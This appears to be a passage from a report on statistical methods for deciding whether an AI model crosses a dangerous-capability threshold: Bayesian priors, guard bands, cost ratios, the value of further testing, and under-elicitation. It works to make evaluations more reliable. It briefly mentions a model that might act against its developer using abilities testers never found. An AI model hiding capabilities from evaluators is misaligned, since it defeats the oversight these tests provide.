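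Careful sampling doesn't fix a dataset that represents the real world badly. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) proposes a method for testing AI products that uses stratified sampling, in which testers draw from each subgroup of cases in proportion to its size. Experts who reviewed the method liked this step, but it doesn't remove bias already in the dataset.

Testers also often run the same task several times and count each run. Like variations on one software flaw, these runs are correlated. If there are m runs per task and the correlation between them is ρ, then n runs carry about as much information as

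n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. Suppose the company's 100 results came from 20 tasks with five runs each, and ρ was 0.5. The test would be worth about 33 independent tasks, and a model at the threshold would pass with c = 41 about 16% of the time instead of 4%. ISO 2859-2 deals with a similar problem, defects that cluster on the same items, by advising inspectors to assume correlation unless they have enough evidence against it. AI testers could adopt that default at once.

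A developer can also build a large, fixed pool of tasks in advance and draw each test from it at random, so that the test tasks really are a random sample. The error rates would then be correct for that pool. Experts would still have to judge whether a model that does badly on the pool would also do badly at real attacks.

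## The probability that a model is below the threshold

An operating characteristic curve gives the chance that a model with a given true ability will pass. A company that already has a score of 44 needs to know the chance that a model with this score is truly below 50. The formula for this conformance probability has so far assumed that testers knew almost nothing about the model beforehand, but they usually know something, and that knowledge can change the decision.

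### From a score to a probability

Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. The prior is a probability distribution for the true value before the test. The likelihood is the probability of the observed score for each possible true value. Multiplying them gives the posterior, the distribution after the test:

posterior(t) = C × prior(t) × likelihood(score, given t)

where t is a possible true value and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The conformance probability is the part of the posterior that lies on the permitted side of the threshold.

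The calculation is easy if the prior and the measurement errors are both normal, because the posterior is then normal too. Suppose the prior has mean y₀ and standard deviation u₀, and the test gives a score yₘ with standard uncertainty uₘ. OIML gives the posterior's mean y and standard deviation u as

y = (y₀/u₀² + yₘ/uₘ²) / (1/u₀² + 1/uₘ²)

u = 1 / √(1/u₀² + 1/uₘ²)

The best estimate is an average of the prior mean and the score, with more weight on whichever is more precise. For an upper limit T, the conformance probability is still p = Φ((T − y)/u), but y and u are now calculated using what the testers knew in advance as well as the score.

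A flat prior treats every value as equally likely, so 1/u₀² is zero, the prior has no effect, and y equals the score. For the example model, p = Φ((50 − 44)/5) = Φ(1.2), or about 0.88, which is the 88% given earlier.

The likelihood is also an assumption, and the one used here treats errors as averaging to zero around the true value. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumption systematically fails for AI models, because question wording, sampling settings and surrounding context can all shift performance in non-random ways. Bayes' theorem, like a guard band, cannot correct for a shift that the testers did not account for.

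### One item or the average

A false-pass risk can refer to one item or to everything a process produces. OIML calls the risk for one item the specific risk, which is 1 − p if the item has passed. The global risk is the probability that an item drawn at random from the process will be bad and pass.

OIML illustrates the global risk with a supplier of resistors, which must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500. The supplier's machine produces resistors that average 1,500 ohms with a standard deviation of 0.12, so about 90% of them conform. The supplier measures each one with a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms and ships those that read within 0.18 ohms of 1,500. Out of 100 resistors, the average result is:

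| | Shipped | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Bad | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Inspection lowers the share of bad resistors among those shipped from 10% to about 1%, but 7 of every 16 resistors the supplier throws away are within tolerance.

The risk for an individual resistor can be far from 1%. One that reads exactly 1,500 is almost certainly good, but one that reads 1,500.18, right at the acceptance limit, has about a 16% chance of being bad. That figure uses the machine's record as a prior. With a flat prior it would be 31%. The record lowers the probability because most resistors are close to 1,500, so a high reading is probably due in part to measurement error.

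A maker that cares only about the average risk can therefore use a narrower guard band. In another OIML example, 4.2% of a factory's ball bearings are bad. If the maker wants at most 0.1% of output to be bad bearings that pass, a guard band of 1.3u is enough. To keep the risk at 0.1% for each bearing, with a flat prior, the maker would need 3.09u.

An AI developer that has just tested a model needs the specific risk. It releases few models, and a low average risk across them would offer little reassurance if this one scored close to the limit. The global risk is more useful for choosing a rule before the scores exist. Greenwood and colleagues similarly describe global risk as concerning measurements that have not yet been made. A regulator that applies one rule to many developers would have reason to consider both risks.

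### How the prior can decide the case

Suppose two groups at the example company disagree, before the test, about how much of the task pool the new model can solve. The previous model solved 30%. One group expects a small improvement, to 35%. The other thinks a new training method has made a big difference and expects 55%. Each group's estimate has a standard deviation of 10 points. The model then scores 44% on the 100-task test, with a u of 5 points.

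| Prior | Estimate after the test | Probability of being below the threshold | Highest score that passes a 95% rule | Chance that a model exactly at the threshold passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 44.0 | 88% | 41 | 4% |
| Centred on 35 | 42.2 | 96% | 44 | 14% |
| Centred on 55 | 46.2 | 80% | 39 | 2% |

If the company requires a conformance probability of at least 95%, the model passes under the first group's prior and fails under the second's, even though both groups accept the same score and arithmetic. Whether 95% is the right requirement depends on how serious each of the two errors would be.

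The test brought the groups' estimates closer together. Before it, the first group would have put the chance that the model was below the threshold at 93%, and the second at 31%. But a score 6 points below the limit was not strong enough evidence to bring them to agreement.

Converting a prior into data shows how much it contributes. These priors have twice the standard uncertainty of the test, so they have a quarter of its weight, the same weight as 25 tasks. The first group in effect adds 25 imaginary tasks of which the model solved about 9, the second group adds 25 of which it solved about 14, and the verdict depends on that difference of about five.

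Some work on AI testing suggests that priors matter less than this. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) found that estimates remained usable with only a few answers per prompt, without becoming more sensitive to the prior. A verdict is more sensitive than an estimate, however, because a two-point shift that hardly matters when estimating a score can move a model across the acceptance limit.

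### Where a prior for a new model could come from

In a factory, the prior comes from measuring earlier items. OIML uses the mean of a sample as the prior mean, and combines the spread among the items with the measurement uncertainty to get the prior standard deviation. The method assumes that the production process is stable and free of drift. No AI developer has a production line like that, and a developer may have made only a few comparable models.

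The obvious starting point for the prior is still the predecessor's score plus the expected improvement. This estimate is uncertain because the predecessor's score has measurement error and because the improvement varies from one generation to the next. If the standard deviation is 5 points for the error and about 9 for the improvement, the prior standard deviation is √(5² + 9²), or about 10. The variation in improvement is hard to estimate from three or four generations. Some developers skip this calculation and judge a new model by comparing it directly with an earlier one.

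Drug regulators have a similar problem when they use results from adults to judge a drug for children. The most detailed official advice on it is in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If a company gave the adult results full weight, those results would often meet the success criterion on their own, whatever the trial in children found. The FDA therefore suggests that it will often be more reasonable to use a prior centred on a benefit like the one seen in adults, but with a wider spread. A new AI model probably differs from its predecessor in less predictable ways than children differ from adults, which is a reason to use an even wider prior.

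A developer could also extrapolate the trend in a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This uses more data than relying on a single predecessor, but the developer has to convert general capability into the share of dangerous tasks that the model would solve, which adds error. Trends are least reliable when a new kind of model arrives, as the first reasoning models did in early 2025.

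Measurements taken during pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, are available early and come from the model itself rather than from related models. They don't capture what later training and better tools will add, so a prior based on them alone would tend to underestimate the model's capability.

The remaining option is to base the prior on forecasts. The FDA accepts that formally collecting experts' judgements can help in some cases. Oke (2026), in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, is more cautious and wants detailed justification from empirical research rather than from the opinions of single experts. For AI, there is often little research on the exact ability in question, so a forecast may be the only basis available. In that case, the prior should probably be wide.

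Statisticians have started to build prior information into AI testing. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a uniform prior by default but lets testers reuse evidence from closely related tasks or versions. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a hierarchical model, which treats results on several tasks as related, so that estimates for tasks with few questions are less erratic. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies the idea across nine benchmarks and warns that such priors can produce an estimate where data are thin but cannot link groups of results that share no models or tools. A developer's estimate for a new model could look precise even though it came almost entirely from the prior.

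Earlier results can also help without serving as a prior. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses information from earlier models to choose which questions to put to a new one. If the predictions from that information are poor, the uncertainty shrinks more slowly. This seems safer than using earlier results as a prior, since poor predictions mainly make the test longer.

### What the developer knows

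The developer usually knows much more about the model than the regulator does, because it has seen the training data, the internal tests and the abandoned versions. In principle its prior is better, but the developer also has a reason to misreport it.

Economists and statisticians have studied this problem in drug approval. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) describes a company that has considerable information about a drug that the regulator lacks. High potential profits can make a trial worthwhile even for a doubtful drug, which raises the regulator's rate of mistaken approvals. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models how a company that knows the regulator's rule decides whether to take part and what to report. A regulator that sets an error rate without considering who will apply may therefore get a different mix of products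 from the one it expected.

*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) proposes that the regulator infer the company's prior from its actions. Suppose a trial costs $50 million, approval is worth $100 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval. A company that pays for the trial must think the drug has at least a 47% chance of working, or it would expect to lose money. The regulator can therefore use 47% as a lower bound on the company's prior.

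This works poorly for AI if tests are cheap compared with the value of a release. Suppose a release is worth $100 million, the test costs $1 million, and a model above the threshold has a 5% chance of passing. A developer that was certain its model was above the threshold would still expect to gain $4 million by taking the test. The regulator could therefore learn nothing from a developer's willingness to be tested unless the test cost more than $5 million or failing carried some further penalty.

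### The objection from convenience

If the prior can decide a borderline case, a developer that wants to release a model can choose a prior under which the model passes. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) argues that an analyst can choose the ingredients of an analysis to make its result a foregone conclusion.

The example company could do this by claiming more confidence. Suppose it keeps the prior centred on 35 but cuts the standard deviation from 10 points to 3. The prior then counts for as much as 278 tasks, which outweighs the 100 tasks in the test. If a model solved 60 of the 100 tasks, well over the threshold, its calculated probability of being below the threshold would still be more than 99.9%. A model exactly at the threshold would pass more than 99% of the time.

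That last figure is available before anyone runs the test, and *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* recommends measuring this sort of bias in advance. The FDA advises against a related practice, which is to judge how much a prior borrows by how far it raises the rate of false approvals for drugs with no effect. Part of its reasoning is that a company that borrows favourable evidence is already assuming that the drug has some effect. This is a fair point about consistency, but a capability policy exists to catch models at the threshold, so a developer should publish the false-pass rate for such a model, whatever prior it defends.

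Another reply is to fix the prior in advance. The FDA wants companies to specify and justify the full prior in the trial protocol, including how they chose their sources, which ones they left out and why. *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings* (2011) quotes earlier FDA guidance, from 2010, that told makers of medical devices to discuss their prior with reviewers before a study began. For AI, the developer has to fix the prior before seeing any results from the new model, including informal ones. Otherwise a team that has watched the model improve for months can write a prior that already allows for the score it expects.

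Fixing the prior early prevents a developer from fitting it to the score, but the prior may still be optimistic from the start. A sceptical prior counters this by giving less probability to the claim the developer would like to make. The FDA suggests using one where, for example, several closely related drugs have failed, though it notes that this has not been standard practice. For a capability threshold, a sceptic would expect the model to be more capable, as the group with the prior at 55 did. The drawback is that, under that prior, a model whose true rate is 40% would pass only 46% of the time, compared with 62% under the flat prior.

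A flat prior isn't neutral either. The FDA points out that a prior that expresses ignorance about one quantity can imply something unintended about another. In the simple item response model, a prior that treats every share of tasks solved as equally likely puts half its probability on abilities within 1.1 units of the tasks' difficulty. Testers who switched to harder tasks would therefore unintentionally raise the ability they expected the AI model to have.

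Developers can also build some doubt into the prior. The FDA describes a mixture prior, which combines an informative prior with a vague one. Suppose the overconfident company gives its narrow prior a weight of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over every share from 0 to 100%. A score of 60 would be so unlikely under the narrow prior that this prior would lose nearly all its weight, and the probability that the model was below the threshold would fall from more than 99.9% to about 3%. A mixture protects best against a prior that is badly wrong, and much less against one that is wrong by a few points, which is enough to decide a close case.

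In close cases, it is most useful to report the result under several priors. The FDA asks for this when a company borrows outside information, and Oke recommends always including a reference analysis with no informative prior. Oke also suggests translating a prior into equivalent data and examining where those data came from as critically as one would for the study's own data. An outsider may not know how to judge "a normal prior with mean 35 and standard deviation 10", but can reasonably ask where 25 extra tasks with 9 successes came from.

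The decision rule also has to cover cases where different priors lead to different decisions. The company could require a pass under the most sceptical prior on a list agreed in advance, or treat disagreement as a sign that the test was too small. If it ran 400 tasks and the model again solved 44%, the probability of being below the threshold would be 99.2% with the flat prior, 99.6% with the prior at 35 and 98.6% with the prior at 55. The model would pass under all three, so the two groups would no longer need to agree on a prior.

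## Weighing the two errors and the value of more testing

The example company requires a conformance probability of 95% but has not said where that number comes from. In decision theory, the required probability depends on how bad each of the two errors would be.

Let C_fp be the cost of a false pass and C_ff the cost of a false fail. Each is the extra loss compared with making the right decision about the same model. If the company passes a model with conformance probability p, there is a probability of 1 − p that the pass is false, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C_fp. If the company fails the model, the expected loss is p × C_ff. Passing is the cheaper choice when

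(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_ff

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_ff)

The required conformance probability depends only on how bad a false pass is relative to a false fail. If the two errors are equally bad, the model passes when its conformance probability is above 50%, a rule called simple acceptance. A requirement of 95% implies that a false pass is 19 times as bad as a false fail, because 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. If a false fail is worse, the required probability drops below 50% and the rule becomes guarded rejection.

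The model that scored 44 has a conformance probability of 0.885, so the odds that it is below the threshold are 0.885 to 0.115, or 7.7 to 1. Its break-even ratio is therefore 7.7, meaning that it should pass if a false pass is less than 7.7 times as bad as a false fail, and fail otherwise.

### From a cost ratio to a guard band

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, convert the cost ratio into a guard band for factory processes. If a false pass is R times as costly as a false fail, the acceptable chance of a false pass is 1/(1 + R), and the guard band follows from the normal curve as before. For the 100-task test, taking u as 5 points throughout, the results are:

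| Cost of a false pass relative to a false fail | Required conformance probability | Guard band | Highest score that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | None | 49 |
| 10 times | 90.9% | 1.34u | 43 |
| 19 times | 95% | 1.65u | 41 |
| 100 times | 99.0% | 2.33u | 38 |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 3.09u | 34 |

Raising the cost ratio from 19 to 1,000 lowers the acceptance limit by only 7 points, so people who disagree enormously about the costs of the two errors may still agree about most models. Jiang and Yang similarly found in simulations that accounting for costs mainly changed decisions near the threshold.

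The ratio between how bad the two errors are can also be calculated from a guard band. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes guard bands as implicit approximations to limits based on cost, so anyone who uses one has in effect chosen a ratio. When ISO narrowed its default guard band from 2u to about 1.65u, it lowered the implied ratio from 43 to 19. Police who want to be 99.9% sure before issuing a speeding ticket are treating a wrongful ticket as 999 times as bad as a missed speeder.

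Costs are easy to count wrongly, as an example from the car industry shows. Hegedűs's Hungarian article on conformity decisions, *A megfelelőség értékelésének átalakítása a bizonytalanságok és kockázatok figyelembevételével*, describes a manufacturer of sensors for stability-control systems. Accepting a good sensor earns the manufacturer 1 unit of profit, and scrapping any sensor costs 3.8 units. Accepting a bad one costs 39 units, because a later test catches it only after workers have built other parts around it.

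A false fail costs 4.8 units, which is the scrapping cost plus the lost profit. A false pass costs 35.2 units, which is 39 minus the 3.8 the maker would have lost on the bad sensor anyway. The ratio of the false-pass cost to the false-fail cost is therefore 7.3, not 39 to 3.8, and the maker should accept a sensor if it is at least 88% likely to be good. At the same ratio, the AI company would narrowly pass its model.

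For a false pass on an AI model, the company should likewise count only the harm that the missing safeguards would have prevented. If they would have stopped half of the misuse, it should count only the harm from that half.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the expected-loss rule to tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Its example is a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. If the harm would show up in one trial in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 trials without a failure. At one in 1,000 the number is 9,204, and at one in 10,000 it is 92,097. The paper describes 915 trials as well within existing practice and 92,097 as out of reach. If the harm is rare, a regulator may therefore be unable to gather the evidence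 that their chosen loss ratio requires.

### What another 300 tasks are worth

If a false fail counts as a loss of 1 and a false pass as a loss of 19, failing the model that scored 44 has an expected loss of 0.885, and passing it has an expected loss of 0.115 × 19, or about 2.2. Failing it is the right choice, but there is an 88% chance that doing so restricts a safe model, so the company might reasonably consider more testing first.

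The value of perfect information is what the company would save, on average, if it could learn the model's true score before deciding. It would then make no errors, so it would save the whole 0.885. No real test can be worth more than this. The value of sample information is the average saving from a particular test that leaves some uncertainty. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies choosing AI projects, uses both quantities and recommends against a pilot that costs more than its information is worth, unless there is a separate stated reason to run it.

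Suppose the company can run 300 more tasks. With 400 tasks in total, u falls from 5 points to 2.5. The company doesn't know what the new estimate will be, but it can work out how far the estimate is likely to move. If the company starts from a flat prior, the new estimate has a normal distribution centred on 44, with a standard deviation of

√(5² − 2.5²) ≈ 4.3

The model will pass if the new estimate is no more than 50 − 1.645 × 2.5, or about 45.9. The chance that the extra tasks will reverse the decision is therefore Φ((45.9 − 44)/4.3), or about 67%.

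Averaged over all possible results, the company would have a 22.1% chance of a false fail and a 0.46% chance of a false pass. The expected loss would be 0.221 + 19 × 0.0046, or about 0.309. This is a reduction of 0.885 − 0.309, or about 0.58 times the loss from a false fail.

If a false fail costs $10 million, the 300 tasks are worth about $5.8 million. Suppose each task costs $1,000 to write and run, and the test delays the release by two weeks at $1 million a week. The total cost is $2.3 million, so the company should run the test. At $3 million a week the total would be $6.3 million, and the company would do better to accept the failing verdict. It could also release the model with the full safeguards and lift them if the model later passes, which would avoid much of the cost of delay.

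Each additional task is worth less than the one before. In the same example, 100 extra tasks would be worth about $3.7 million and 900 about $7.2 million, while perfect information would be worth $8.8 million.

The value of testing also depends on how close the decision is. At 19 to 1, the company is indifferent between passing and failing at a score of about 41.8. The table shows the value of more information for different scores on the first 100 tasks, in units of the loss from a false fail.

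| First score | Current verdict | Value of perfect information | Value of 300 more tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Pass | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 40 | Pass | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 42 | Fail | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 44 | Fail | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 48 | Fail | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 55 | Fail | 0.16 | 0.01 |

More testing is most valuable near the point of indifference, where even a small shift in the estimate can change the decision. At an estimate of 55, the model still has a 16% chance of being below the threshold, so perfect information would have some value. But 300 more tasks would reverse the decision less than 2% of the time, so they are almost worthless here.

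Metrologists have made similar calculations for some time. Hegedűs describes a 2006 paper in which Forbes adds measuring again to the usual choices of accepting or rejecting an item, and picks the option with the lowest expected cost. Pendrill (2010), in *Optimised uncertainty and cost operating characteristics*, adds the cost of testing to the cost of wrong decisions and looks for the amount of measurement that minimises the total.

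In an OIML example that uses simple acceptance, a factory cuts its measurement uncertainty to a fifth, which reduces false passes from about 0.1% of items to 0.04% and false fails from about 1.5% to 0.07%. Most of the benefit goes to the producer. OIML notes that whether the better instruments are worth buying depends on what they cost and how much money the avoided mistakes would save.

Even small improvements to a test can be worth a lot when it guides many decisions. *An Economic Model for the Value Attributable to High-Quality Calibrations* (King and Nayak, 2023), written for the UK's National Physical Laboratory, gives a stylised example in which a rise of about 3% in measurement uncertainty increases the cost of mistakes by 0.8% of a firm's output. An AI developer makes far fewer decisions, so the stakes of each one have to justify the cost of a better test.

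### Testing while models improve

The calculation so far assumes that 300 suitable tasks are available when the company needs them. In practice, testers have to build harder tests as models improve, and they may fall behind. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) simulates this problem.

The model puts danger on a single scale, and each test checks for a particular level. The model assumes that a test can miss a level the AI system has reached but never detects one it hasn't reached. The testers' estimate is the highest level they detect, so it can be too low but never too high.

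The quality of the tests is a sensitivity r, which can vary along the scale. If r is constant above the threshold, the probability that testers miss a system that is a distance d past the threshold is

P(miss) = e^(−r × d)

With r = 0.5, testers would miss a system one unit past the threshold 61% of the time and a system five units past it 8% of the time.

Bova and colleagues chose illustrative numbers rather than fitting them to real evaluations. Their scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. They compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. When sensitivity was the same at every level, the more sensitive set detected the crossing an average of 0.5 steps late, and the less sensitive set 1.5 steps late. The less sensitive set missed the crossing entirely in just under 10% of cases.

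They then cut the sensitivity sharply above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing altogether was about 10% for the better set and 40% for the weaker one. When they also moved the threshold above this drop, both sets missed the crossing more than 80% of the time.

Testing can fail in two ways in this model. The estimate of danger can fall further below the truth as systems outgrow the tests, and testers can detect a threshold crossing late or not at all. Fixing one problem doesn't necessarily fix the other. If evaluators concentrate on levels well above the threshold, they may eventually catch a dangerous system, but they will have badly underestimated the danger until then and had little time to prepare.

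One cause of these failures is uncertainty about how fast danger will rise. If evaluators knew how dangerous the next system will be, they could put all their effort into tests at or just below that level. Instead they have to forecast it, and their forecasts depend on earlier estimates that were probably too low, so the errors can build up.

Competition is another cause, because developers racing to release products have reasons to keep testing short and spend less on new tests. In the simulation, early investment keeps the estimates accurate for a while, and the bias shrinks. Then systems outgrow the tests that early investment paid for, and a large bias appears just past the threshold. A good testing record could therefore be misleading if spending on new tests has already fallen.

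Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe levels. They find that delay makes good testing more expensive, because evaluators have less time to build tests and less information about where to aim them.

A developer can't use the model to decide how large the budget should be. The model has no false alarms, so it has no false fails to weigh against the false passes, and Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer the sensitivity of real evaluations. But the model shows why a developer should value tests before needing them. The 300 tasks are worth $5.8 million to the example company only if it can get them written in time.

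### Why the costs are unequal for AI

A false fail is usually easier to undo than a false pass. A company that has wrongly restricted a model can test it again next month and lift the restrictions. After a false pass, a company that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies. If it runs the model on its own servers instead, it can withdraw access but can't reverse harm that users have already done. This raises the cost ratio, because a mistake that lasts a month generally does less harm than a permanent one.

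The harm from a false pass may also be extremely large but unlikely, which makes its expected cost very hard to estimate. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose a false pass has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200 billion of damage that safeguards would have prevented. Its expected cost is $200 million, 20 times the $10 million cost of a false fail. The ratio falls to 2 if the chance is 1 in 10,000 and rises to 200 if it is 1 in 100. The model that scored 44 has a break-even ratio of 7.7, so it should pass if the chance is 1 in 10,000 and fail if it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. Nobody has enough experience of such events to say with confidence which of these probabilities is closest.

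A false fail can also deny a model's benefits to researchers, or to defenders who need to fix security flaws. If these losses raised the cost of a false fail from $10 million to $50 million, the ratio would fall from 20 to 4, and the model should pass. The developer might leave out some of these benefits, just as it might leave out harm to people who aren't its customers.

The size of the error also matters, but the expected-loss rule used here assigns the same loss to every false pass, however far the model is above the threshold. If the model that scored 44 is truly above 50, it is probably not far above, with an average true score of about 52.4. A model at 52 may be only slightly more dangerous than one at 49, although a policy treats them very differently. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that losses could vary with the size of the error, but keep two fixed losses because they are easier to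 interpret and apply. For a capability threshold, that simplification is reasonable only if the loss assigned to a false pass reflects models slightly above the threshold as well as the worst imaginable case.

### When nobody can estimate the costs

A sceptic could object that the precision is false because the answer depends on costs that nobody knows. The problem also arises outside AI. In *How to elicit a cost function?*, Commeau and Parent (2015) used decision theory to design a sampling plan for a factory that makes diced bacon, and called the results "lessons of hope and disappointment". They observe that the theory is attractive but that people seldom seem to apply it to specific cases. The costs of a cyberattack that has never happened are presumably harder to estimate than those of substandard bacon.

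The company can report the break-even ratio instead of estimating exactly how bad each error is. It can say that the model should pass if a false pass is less than 7.7 times as bad as a false fail, without claiming that the true ratio is exactly 19. Decision makers then only need to judge whether the true ratio is above or below 7.7. Someone who thinks it is at least 50 and someone who thinks it is at least 500 would both fail the model, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

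This doesn't help if the plausible range includes the break-even ratio, as the range from 2 to 200 does here. More testing can still help by moving the break-even ratio. If the model again solved 44% on a total of 400 tasks, the break-even ratio would rise from 7.7 to about 120. Anyone who put the true ratio below 120 would then agree to pass the model, though someone who put it at 200 would not.

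The company should also show how the break-even ratio depends on the prior. With 100 tasks, the ratio is about 24 for the group that expected a score of 35 and about 4 for the group that expected 55. With 400 tasks and the same 44% score, the ratios are about 280 and 72.

All these ratios hold only if the score has no hidden bias. If weak prompting had lowered the score by 4 points, the break-even ratio after 100 tasks would be 1.9 rather than 7.7. Running 300 more tasks with the same prompts would not reveal the bias.

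## When tests understate what a model can do

"Elicitation" is the prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Under-elicitation means drawing out less than the model can do. Weak prompting, the hidden bias in the last example, is one form of under-elicitation.

The resulting error is mostly an underestimate, because a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into a test server has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, or it may have lacked a tool, run out of budget, misread a vague prompt or refused because its developer trained it to. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) also attributes some failures to incidental obstacles such as rate limits and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. An attacker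 can solve a CAPTCHA by hand and carry on, but testers can't do that across hundreds of tasks.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they got the most out of the model. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in a security benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model a new scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and a procedure for working through a task. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

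Testers can show that a model has reached a capability threshold with a lower bound on its abilities, but they need an upper bound to rule that out. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a modest upper bound can be enough for misuse, because testers only have to get more out of the model than the likely attackers would. They consider the problem much harder for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, since it might use abilities that no tester found.

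### Putting the bias into the calculation

A simple way to represent under-elicitation is

true value = measured value + b, with b ≥ 0

where b is the number of points lost to poor elicitation, and the random error from sampling tasks comes on top. The true value is now the share of the task pool that the model would solve with the best elicitation a realistic attacker could manage. Metrologists would correct for b if they knew it, but here the company can usually give only a range.

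Take the model that scored 44 against a threshold of 50, with a u of 5 points. For any given b, the probability that the model is below the threshold is Φ((50 − 44 − b)/5). If the company considers every value of b from 0 to 10 equally likely, it averages over them:

p = (1/10) ∫₀¹⁰ Φ((6 − b)/5) db ≈ 0.57

The probability was 0.88 without the bias. Accounting for the bias lowers the break-even ratio from 7.7 to 1.3, so the model should fail if a false pass is more than 1.3 times as bad as a false fail.

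Testing the model on more tasks barely helps. If it again solved 44% of 400 tasks, the probability of being below the threshold would be 59%, compared with 99% when the company assumed no bias. With unlimited tasks, the probability would be 60%, because the model would then be below the threshold whenever b was less than 6.

A larger test can worsen the effect of weak elicitation if its guard band covers only random error. The three tests designed earlier, with 100, 268 and 1,000 tasks, each passed a model at the threshold about 5% of the time. If weak elicitation lowered that model's score by 8 points, the model would pass the 100-task test 46% of the time, the 268-task test 84% of the time and the 1,000-task test more than 99.9% of the time. The model passes the largest test most often because that test has the pass mark closest to the threshold and measures the lowered score very precisely.

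The company can build a one-sided allowance into the acceptance limit. It subtracts the average expected bias from the threshold and adds the uncertainty about the bias to the guard band:

A = T − b̄ − 1.645 × √(u² + u_b²)

If b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, its average b̄ is 5 and its standard deviation u_b is 10/√12, or about 2.9. The acceptance limit is then 50 − 5 − 9.5 = 35.5. The table gives the results for other assumptions, all with 100 tasks.

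| Assumed bias, in points | Probability that a model scoring 44 is below the threshold | Highest score that passes a 95% rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 41 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 5 | 75% | 38 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10 | 57% | 35 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 20 | 31% | 27 |
| Exactly 10 | 21% | 31 |

The allowance makes false fails more likely. If testers drew out everything a model could do and its true rate was 40%, it would pass only 18% of the time with a limit of 35, compared with 62% with a limit of 41. A developer can avoid some of these false fails by showing that its elicitation was good. Halving the range of b from 10 points to 5 raises the acceptance limit to about 39, roughly as much as quadrupling the number of tasks would.

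A fixed number of points is a simplification, because better elicitation probably raises scores most on tasks near the limit of what the model can do, and little on tasks it nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The range should therefore come from the test in question, or one of similar difficulty.

### How large the gaps are

The best recent evidence on computing budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They gave the models repeated chances to submit an answer and budgets far above the usual defaults, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

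| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
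| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The software benchmarks had little left to gain, partly because testers already give models large budgets on them. That does not explain the HealthBench result, where the budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect.

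A developer can check whether the token budget was too small by plotting the score against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the end of the budget, the model would probably have scored higher with more tokens. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models the institute tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models also tended to gain more from large budgets, so an estimate of b from last year's model is probably too low for this year's.

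In half of the main runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct. This nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 points to 15.5. Whether to count the extra points depends on the threat. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit worked, while someone following advice on a laboratory procedure may not know for weeks.

Scaffolds can matter even more. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points across scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's varied by only 6. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from a better scaffold on these tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds.

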